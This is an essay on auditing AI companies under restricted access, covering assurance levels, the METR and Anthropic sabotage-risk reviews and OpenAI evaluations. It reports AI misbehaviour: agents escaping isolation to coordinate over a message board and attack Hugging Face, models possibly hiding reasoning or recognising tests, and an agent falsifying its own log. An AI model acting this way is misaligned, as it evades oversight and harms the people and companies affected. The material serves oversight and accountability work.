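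Sometimes the missing evidence belongs to a third party, such as a cloud provider that runs the company's servers and won't release its logs. Companies that report on sustainability have similar trouble getting information from their suppliers. According to New Zealand's XRB, which sets the country's reporting standards, the international standard for auditing such reports doesn't reduce the auditor's duty to gather enough evidence when this happens. If she can't get it, she may have to modify her conclusion.

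Qualifying a conclusion is different from lowering the level of assurance. An auditor can give reasonable assurance about 9,500 records and qualify her conclusion for the other 500. If she had done less work on all the records, she would give limited assurance, usually worded negatively as a statement that she found nothing to suggest a problem.

| What the auditor could examine | Conclusion on whether staff followed the two-person rule |
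| --- | --- |
| A random sample from all 10,000 records | Reasonable assurance that fewer than 1% of copies lacked approval |
| A random sample from 9,500, with one project's 500 records withheld | The same assurance, qualified for that project |
| Interviews and monthly totals | Limited assurance, that she found nothing to suggest staff broke the rule |
| None of the identity system's logs, on which all the approvals depend | No conclusion |

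When an auditor gives only limited assurance because it was denied access, the explanation that Gomez and colleagues ask for is essential. From the label "limited assurance" alone, the board can't tell whether its auditors chose a quick review or were refused a file they had asked for.

Brundage and colleagues go further than these standards. If an AI company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. They cite both the international and the US standard as precedents, but the standards only partly support this. Under both, an adverse opinion requires evidence that the accounts are wrong, and a refusal leads to a qualified opinion or none. The IAASB does mention that a restriction by management may affect how the auditor assesses the risk of fraud. An internal auditor could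 reasonably do the same and test the open records harder after an unexplained refusal. But she shouldn't report a control as failed solely because she was denied access to a file.

### Wording the conclusion

The PCAOB does not allow an auditor to write that the accounts are sound "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception has to concern the possible effects on the accounts. It also considers "subject to" too weak. These rules direct the reader's attention to the right thing. If an auditor didn't read 500 records, the board should worry about what those records may contain rather than the omission itself.

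For the two-person rule, an internal auditor could write something like this (the details are invented):

> Internal audit examined whether two authorised people approved every copy of model weights last year. Except for the possible effects of 500 withheld records, it has reasonable assurance that fewer than 1% of copies lacked two valid approvals. The company logged 10,000 copies. The security team withheld the records of 500, all from one project, because they show where the company stores an unreleased model. Internal audit asked for one cleared auditor to read 59 of them in a supervised room, but the audit committee refused on 12 February. Internal audit drew 299 of the other 9,500 records at random and found no failures. It can't say whether staff on the withheld project followed the rule. If none of the 500 copies had two valid approvals, as many as 5.95% of all copies could have lacked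 them. The board should not rely on this report when it decides whether the unreleased model is secure. The restriction doesn't affect the conclusion that the rule is well designed, which rests on the written procedure.

The wording identifies which records are missing, why they were withheld, who decided, what alternative internal audit proposed, and which conclusions the gap does and doesn't affect. It contains no secrets, so the company has little reason to redact it. If even the project's existence is secret, the version for general managers could mention only "one project", while the board gets the name.

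### The AI Assurance Levels

The terms "limited" and "reasonable" come from fields where auditors broadly agree on how much work each requires, which nobody has settled yet for AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of a whole company. Each level includes the access required by those below it.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it could still miss |
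| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Querying several versions of the model, with filters on and off; an organisation chart; written statements by management | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in anything the auditors didn't sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
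| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; inspection of weights, data and hardware; visits at short notice by several independent teams | New ways of cheating that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

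The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when the paper appeared, but it suggests that with heavy investment AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

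The main difference between the levels is how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 she takes most of its statements at face value. At AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she gathers directly, but she still assumes that the areas she sampled are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving her. At AAL-3 she could catch most concealment, but according to the paper, a very sceptical party, such as a rival government, still wouldn't rely on this level when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for such parties, and its tools include destructive tests of sample chips and rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

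A company that withholds 500 of 10,000 records could probably still have an AAL-2 audit, because auditors at that level work from samples. A final refusal to show the auditor something she is concerned about seems incompatible with AAL-3, which gives her the authority to examine anything.

An internal auditor shouldn't claim one of these levels for her own work, because she is usually testing one control and the levels describe confidence in a whole company. Brundage and colleagues also consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on its own, and at AAL-3 they require funding from outside the audited company. The scale has a weakness here because it combines access, time, methods and independence in a single grade. An internal auditor might have AAL-3 access but less independence than AAL-1 requires, so no single level would describe her position. Her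 board could still use the access column as a checklist of what it has and hasn't allowed her to see.

### When the audited party may be deceiving her

Deception affects some sampling results much more than others. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 copies lacked approval. If the company withholds 500 records for reasons unrelated to approvals, about 190 of the failures will remain among the open records, and a random sample of 299 has a 99.8% chance of including at least one. If the team knows which copies lacked approval and puts all 200 among the records it withholds, the sample will never include a failure. An auditor who ignores the withheld records will then report an excellent result because the team cheated. The bound of 5.95% still holds because it counts every withheld record as a failure.

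She has no such bound for forgery. If somebody has added false approvals to the log, she could read all 10,000 records and still not know how many copies were really approved. To detect this, she needs evidence from outside the audited team. Accountants often write directly to a company's customers to confirm what they owe. An internal auditor could ask the people named in 59 approvals whether they gave them, and compare the times of the approvals with login records from another department. If management stopped her from contacting those people, she should treat that as a scope limitation, as accountants do when management stops them from confirming a balance with a customer.

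A single employee, or an AI agent that can write to its own log, may also deceive the auditor without management knowing. An auditor who trusts the executives she deals with can easily miss this. ICAP, Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants, reports that the revised international standard on fraud adds a "stand-back" step for reasons like this. Before concluding, the auditor reassesses the risk of fraud and whether she has enough evidence. In an internal audit at an AI company, that would be a good moment to compare all the refusals, redactions and missing logs. Each may have an innocent explanation, but comparing them may show that they all concern the same week or the same manager.

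### Whether partial assurance is better than none

Brundage and colleagues defend even the lowest of their levels. They acknowledge that some professional standards wouldn't count such work as an audit, but argue that it still provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's assessment of itself. An auditor with narrow access can find glaring faults, and staff who expect her to look may fix some of them beforehand. If she refused to report until she had seen everything, the company's board might never receive a report.

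Readers may remember the favourable findings and forget the exceptions. To guard against this, the PCAOB restricts what an auditor may write when she gives no opinion. She shouldn't list the procedures she carried out, because they may overshadow the disclaimer, and she may not add favourable opinions on individual items. Readers of an internal audit could make the same mistake if it finds 19 controls in good order but reaches no conclusion on the one that stops people from copying the weights.

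An audit can also be entirely accurate about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a flagship product that is well controlled while a riskier model elsewhere in the company escapes attention. Directors who read "reasonable assurance over access controls" may not realise that it covers only the product. They might then approve a release or cut the security budget based on an audit that did not cover the riskier model.

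Partial assurance seems better than none when the board can see which decisions it supports. Suppose the directors would stop work on a model if more than 3% of the copies of weights lacked approval. If the auditor can only give an upper bound of 5.95%, they can't tell whether to stop, so the report gives them little reassurance, however many clean records it describes. An upper bound of 1.2%, at 90% confidence, is below their limit, and getting it took one cleared auditor and 59 records. If the company won't allow this access, the auditor should first state the conclusion she couldn't reach, then describe the 19 sound controls. Unlike the accountants, she can still list what she tested, because her board needs the detail to manage those controls.

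## How access worked in reviews of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

No frontier AI company appears to have published an internal audit of its safety work. The closest public example is from 2025, when a team of Anthropic employees reviewed the company's report on the dangers of its models. METR, an outside reviewer, examined the same report over the same months with much the same material. The later cases all involve outside reviewers.

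### Two reviews of one Anthropic report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not quite negligible. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report argued that the model was too unreliable to carry out complex plans, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and that it probably had no lasting dangerous goals. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for more capable models, so no release depended on its conclusion.

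Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team did the internal review. Anthropic let the team read every passage cut from the public version and asked it whether the cuts were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). This added little risk, because Anthropic's technical employees in general could read those passages too. Anthropic's Sam Bowman says in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had "access to all the same information", checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

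This team resembles a second-line function, which challenges the people who manage a risk. It isn't an internal audit function as the Institute of Internal Auditors defines one. Anthropic calls the team independent, but its members are employees who were reviewing their colleagues' work, and Anthropic doesn't mention a reporting line to the board in its account of the exercise.

METR had extensive access, though less than Anthropic's internal team. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR group the unredacted report, a draft of the internal team's review, and sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour. The group also saw internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. Anthropic let the group question its staff in a shared chat channel and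 ask the evaluator Apollo Research what it had noticed in an early version of the model.

METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusion would depend on. These included that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability, and that METR knew of every special tool or setting that could make the model more capable. Such a checklist helps because management has to confirm or deny precise statements, and a false answer is harder to excuse later than an omission.

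METR wanted to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. One interview is weak evidence, because even if one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was false and would have said so, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would have had only a 20% chance of revealing it. Interviews with ten would have had about an 89% chance.

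### The mistake that METR's questions uncovered

The most useful exchange concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic read partly to spot bad intentions. If training had penalised writing down harmful thoughts, the model might have learned to leave them out without changing what it did. In the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

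Anthropic acknowledged "internal miscommunications about this topic" that "became clear only in response to questions from METR", in a passage quoted in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*. The internal team had the same information as the people who wrote the report, but didn't catch the mistake before METR asked. A plausible reason is that colleagues who share a mistaken belief don't think to check it. One episode can't establish that outsiders are better at finding such mistakes, and the internal team may have caught other errors before METR saw the draft.

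Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 resembled earlier models with which the company had more experience. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more "effective compute" it had used to train Opus 4. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in algorithms. METR received some of the method behind this important estimate but could not directly verify its accuracy. An internal auditor could have traced the figure back to the computing records.

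Anthropic also withheld the same compute estimate from the public. Its cuts covered how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR judged the cuts reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked all of them. It considered only the compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 material to its assessment. Readers have to rely on METR for those points, which METR itself had to take on trust from Anthropic.

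METR agreed that the risk was low but still had three significant disagreements with the final report and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version of its review. Its main concern was that the model might reason about bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything down, so Anthropic's tests would miss it. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model hadn't recognised its tests. Access to withheld documents wouldn't have resolved either concern.

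Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could read METR's review before publication. METR understood this as a way to prevent leaks rather than to let Anthropic approve the conclusions, and Anthropic asked for no changes. The checklist questions are public, but METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026

In February and March 2026, METR reviewed a later Anthropic sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) exists in two versions because Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first draft. Because of those revisions, METR dropped two significant and six minor objections from the second version. METR recommends reading the first version, which assesses the report as METR originally received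 it.

Internal auditors have the same choice when management fixes a problem before the audit report is finished. A board that sees only the corrected document will think better of management's judgement than it should, because it won't know that the first draft was overconfident. An auditor can avoid this by reporting both the original finding and the fix.

METR saw all five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report. Anthropic gave the same text to the Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly. Anthropic said four of the cuts protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR considered all five defensible, with small reservations. It thought one of the four contained commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little downside. The removed text had little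 influence on METR's conclusions.

METR learned more by asking Anthropic over two dozen questions. For example, Anthropic had used an AI system to scan the model's training tasks for anything that rewarded seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand, which reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

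METR was able to question one piece of evidence without seeing any secret documents. Anthropic's case that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher rested mainly on a staff survey, in which none of the 16 participants thought it could be made to do so within three months. METR pointed out that, according to Anthropic's published account, three of them had first thought it likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up had put pressure on them but couldn't tell how much. An internal auditor could have read the follow-up messages and interviewed the five participants.

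METR remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so that conclusion rested partly on evidence anyone could have observed.

Anthropic could remove sensitive information from this review and veto its publication, which was more power than it had used in 2025. METR says the veto was there because the process is still a pilot, and it wants future agreements to cover only redactions. METR rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and says that none of its main conclusions depended on the missing detail. Even unused, the veto could have affected the report, since a reviewer who knows that a company can block publication may choose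 milder words.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of another Anthropic claim, that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. Anthropic again shared non-public material, and METR again recommended its original review over an updated one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) includes in its evidence the five removed passages and Anthropic's answers from the earlier review. Reusing them meant that Anthropic didn't have to expose the same secrets to a new group of people, but also that any false answer from February could affect both reviews.

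Another exercise came closer to what auditors call a test of operating effectiveness. METR reports on its website that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure the AI agents it runs internally, and found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who had read only a description of the monitoring would probably have missed them, because people usually fix the gaps they know about instead of documenting them.

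By the autumn, METR's work for Anthropic could be quite narrow. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 concentrated on whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR said its summary did not cover whether the model follows its intended goals. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text and took no payment. Someone who read only that METR had "assessed Opus 5.5" could easily assume it had examined both questions.

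### Evaluations of OpenAI's models

METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b using only documents, not the model's weights. It could therefore assess the method, but not whether OpenAI's staff carried out the tests properly or whether the reported scores were correct. METR published a summary of the review in October 2025.

OpenAI intended to publish this model's weights, so the restriction soon lost most of its security value. Anyone can now repeat such tests, but an error found after the release would have been found too late. The best time to give a reviewer the weights of such a model is therefore shortly before release, when a leak would do the least additional harm and a bad result could still stop the release.

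OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning traces for a limited time, which restricts follow-up work. For example, an evaluator who notices a strange phrase in the traces after access ends can't run new tests to find out what the phrase means.

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 also used an assurance checklist. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR left out of the public report: details and wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of this had affected the conclusions. A short, specific list like this is more informative than a bare assurance that the omissions were minor.

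Reviewers had the least time before the release of OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days and narrowed its assessment to fit, but received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that some evaluators have adopted, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A company that wanted more from its reviewers could start by giving them more time, which in most cases would not reveal any new kind of secret.

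### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI announced it would work with METR on "a third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident" (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI. According to METR, they spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

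Reuters reports that the investigation ran longer than the investigators had planned, to six days over three visits, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would have had to write their report from the incomplete set. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

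According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators had the transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. Even the fuller set of transcripts had small gaps. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating through the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

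The date range limited the investigation more than the missing transcripts did. The version on Redwood's website gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out May, when the behaviour first emerged, and the week after the attack, when OpenAI worked out what had happened. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did but not why OpenAI's staff missed the warnings. The public's source on that question is OpenAI's own report, which, according to noze, METR did not see before publication.

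An internal auditor would probably have cared most about whether staff escalated an alert on time, which was out of scope. That is a question about controls, and the records needed to answer it (tickets, messages, alert times) are mostly less dangerous than 1,300 transcripts of agents attacking a company. OpenAI therefore gave outsiders the more sensitive evidence but did not have them check the claim about its own conduct. It may have had a good reason, such as the need to publish within weeks, but checking that claim would be a natural job for its internal auditors.

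OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. According to a statement at the top of METR's report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where noted. The investigators also told Reuters that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

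That acknowledgement is unusually candid, and no redaction rule can remove the pressure it describes. One commenter on METR's report criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted the law to require it if companies refused.

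### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They could watch training, talk to staff, and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic chose Accenture as the first evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

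The choice of Accenture drew an objection. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic will also pay Accenture for the evaluation. NPR notes that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

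This seems a serious objection, because Accenture could lose sales if Faculty published a damaging report, even if Faculty's staff never thought about those sales. Giving the evaluators separate management and pay would help but wouldn't remove the parent company's interest. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would fund their own work. The non-profits would be more independent in that respect but would have less money to hire people able to make full use of an employee's access.

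Editorial control became the main point of dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies were still asking for strict control. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have changed.

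Both companies disputed at least part of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

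A company's right to redact a report can come close to a right to approve it if the contract defines "confidential" broadly. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. If the term covers everything they learn on the premises, the company can block almost any finding without having asked for editorial control. Another person told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments over redactions.

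The most useful protection so far is METR's practice of stating publicly whether anything the company removed was material to METR's conclusions. This works only if the company can't remove that statement too. Anthropic's approval right over new firms raises this problem, and it isn't clear whether Faculty counts as a new firm. An approval right would be easier to defend if it expired on a fixed date or covered only named categories of secret, rather than lasting until the company feels comfortable.

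According to Reuters, the companies were also considering having employees watch embedded evaluators as they work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both restrictions are meant to address a fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

A ban on simultaneous work is reasonable because it would reduce the chance of careless mixing of information without too great a burden, though it doesn't stop somebody from moving to a competitor the following month. Observers seem a worse idea, because they would learn what an evaluator suspects, and staff would be less frank about a manager's mistakes with a colleague in the room. If a company insists on observers, it could choose them from outside the team under review and keep them out of interviews.

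Employees who talk to evaluators may be taking a risk. OpenAI dismissed three employees over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, which OpenAI denied. These accounts don't establish that OpenAI punished anyone for cooperating, but employees who hear about the case may still decide to tell reviewers as little as possible.

A company can reduce this fear by telling its staff in writing who the reviewers are, what they may discuss with them, and through which channel. Anthropic's open call for volunteers in 2025 partly did this, because employees who answered it knew the company had invited the conversation. More than 200 researchers have signed the evaluators' minimum conditions, which include protection from retaliation, broad access and independent control of findings. When Reuters reported on the talks in October, Anthropic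 had said that what its embedded evaluators could see and how they would report were still under discussion.

### The restriction that mattered most in each case

The table lists the restriction that probably weakened each conclusion most. These are judgements, and those for Apollo and the gpt-oss review rest on brief descriptions.

| Review | What probably weakened the conclusion most |
| --- | --- |
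| Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team, 2025 pilot report | The reviewers' dependence on the company, since they had all the information |
| METR, 2025 pilot report | Training figures it couldn't verify, and only one staff interview |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | Tests that Anthropic had not run or had run weakly |
| METR, OpenAI's gpt-oss method | No access to the model, so METR could assess only the design |
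| Apollo Research, OpenAI's reasoning traces | The time limit |
| SecureBio, OpenAI's Astra | Four business days instead of the 20 that evaluators recommend |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face attack | Dates that excluded the early warnings and OpenAI's response |

Withheld secrets were the main problem in at most two of the seven reviews, METR's reviews of the pilot report and of the gpt-oss method. In the other five, the companies could have strengthened the conclusions considerably by allowing more time, widening the period under review, or running a better test. These changes carry some security risk, because reviewers who stay longer learn more, but much less than giving someone a copy of the weights.

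The comparison is biased, however, because it includes only reviews that companies agreed to and let the reviewers publish. A company with a secret that would have ruined a review could have declined it, and the table would not include that case. Internal auditors may meet more refusals than these reviewers did, since they are supposed to choose their own subjects.

### Whether reviewers have leaked anything

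No public account of these reviews traces a leak of a company's secrets to a reviewer. The closest cases are two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August. METR and its security consultants believe the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either.

METR had prepared for such attacks by dividing information among its staff. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, even when talking to others who know what it is. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Its list of easy mistakes includes letting calendar entries appear on the screens outside meeting rooms and confirming that METR does not have access to something, because people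 can then work out what it does have.

In March 2026, one of METR's researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in the login page silently disabled it, and an attacker got in and asked an agent for its access key. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its normal work also uses models heavily, and partly because the developer had given it the credits free, so there was no bill to question. The key worked only for models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive, so the division of information limited the harm even though the server was badly protected.

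In May, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only results from public models, but some sensitive model data had been included by mistake. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time and incidentally reached that part of the site. METR says it has no evidence that they found the fault or read any non-public data. An independent security researcher did find the fault, and METR paid them a reward. METR had already taken the site down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the problem.

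An internal audit team could make the same mistake by saving a log extract in the folder for policies. Folder permissions don't protect a file saved in the wrong folder, so the team should search its less protected folders for sensitive material periodically, and always before an audit closes.

Both incidents are known because METR chose to describe them, and other reviewers may have had incidents that they did not disclose or never detected. The absence of a known leak is also much better evidence that no files were stolen than that no know-how was passed on, because stealing a file may leave a trace in a server log, while an evaluator can mention a training method to a friend at another company without leaving any record.
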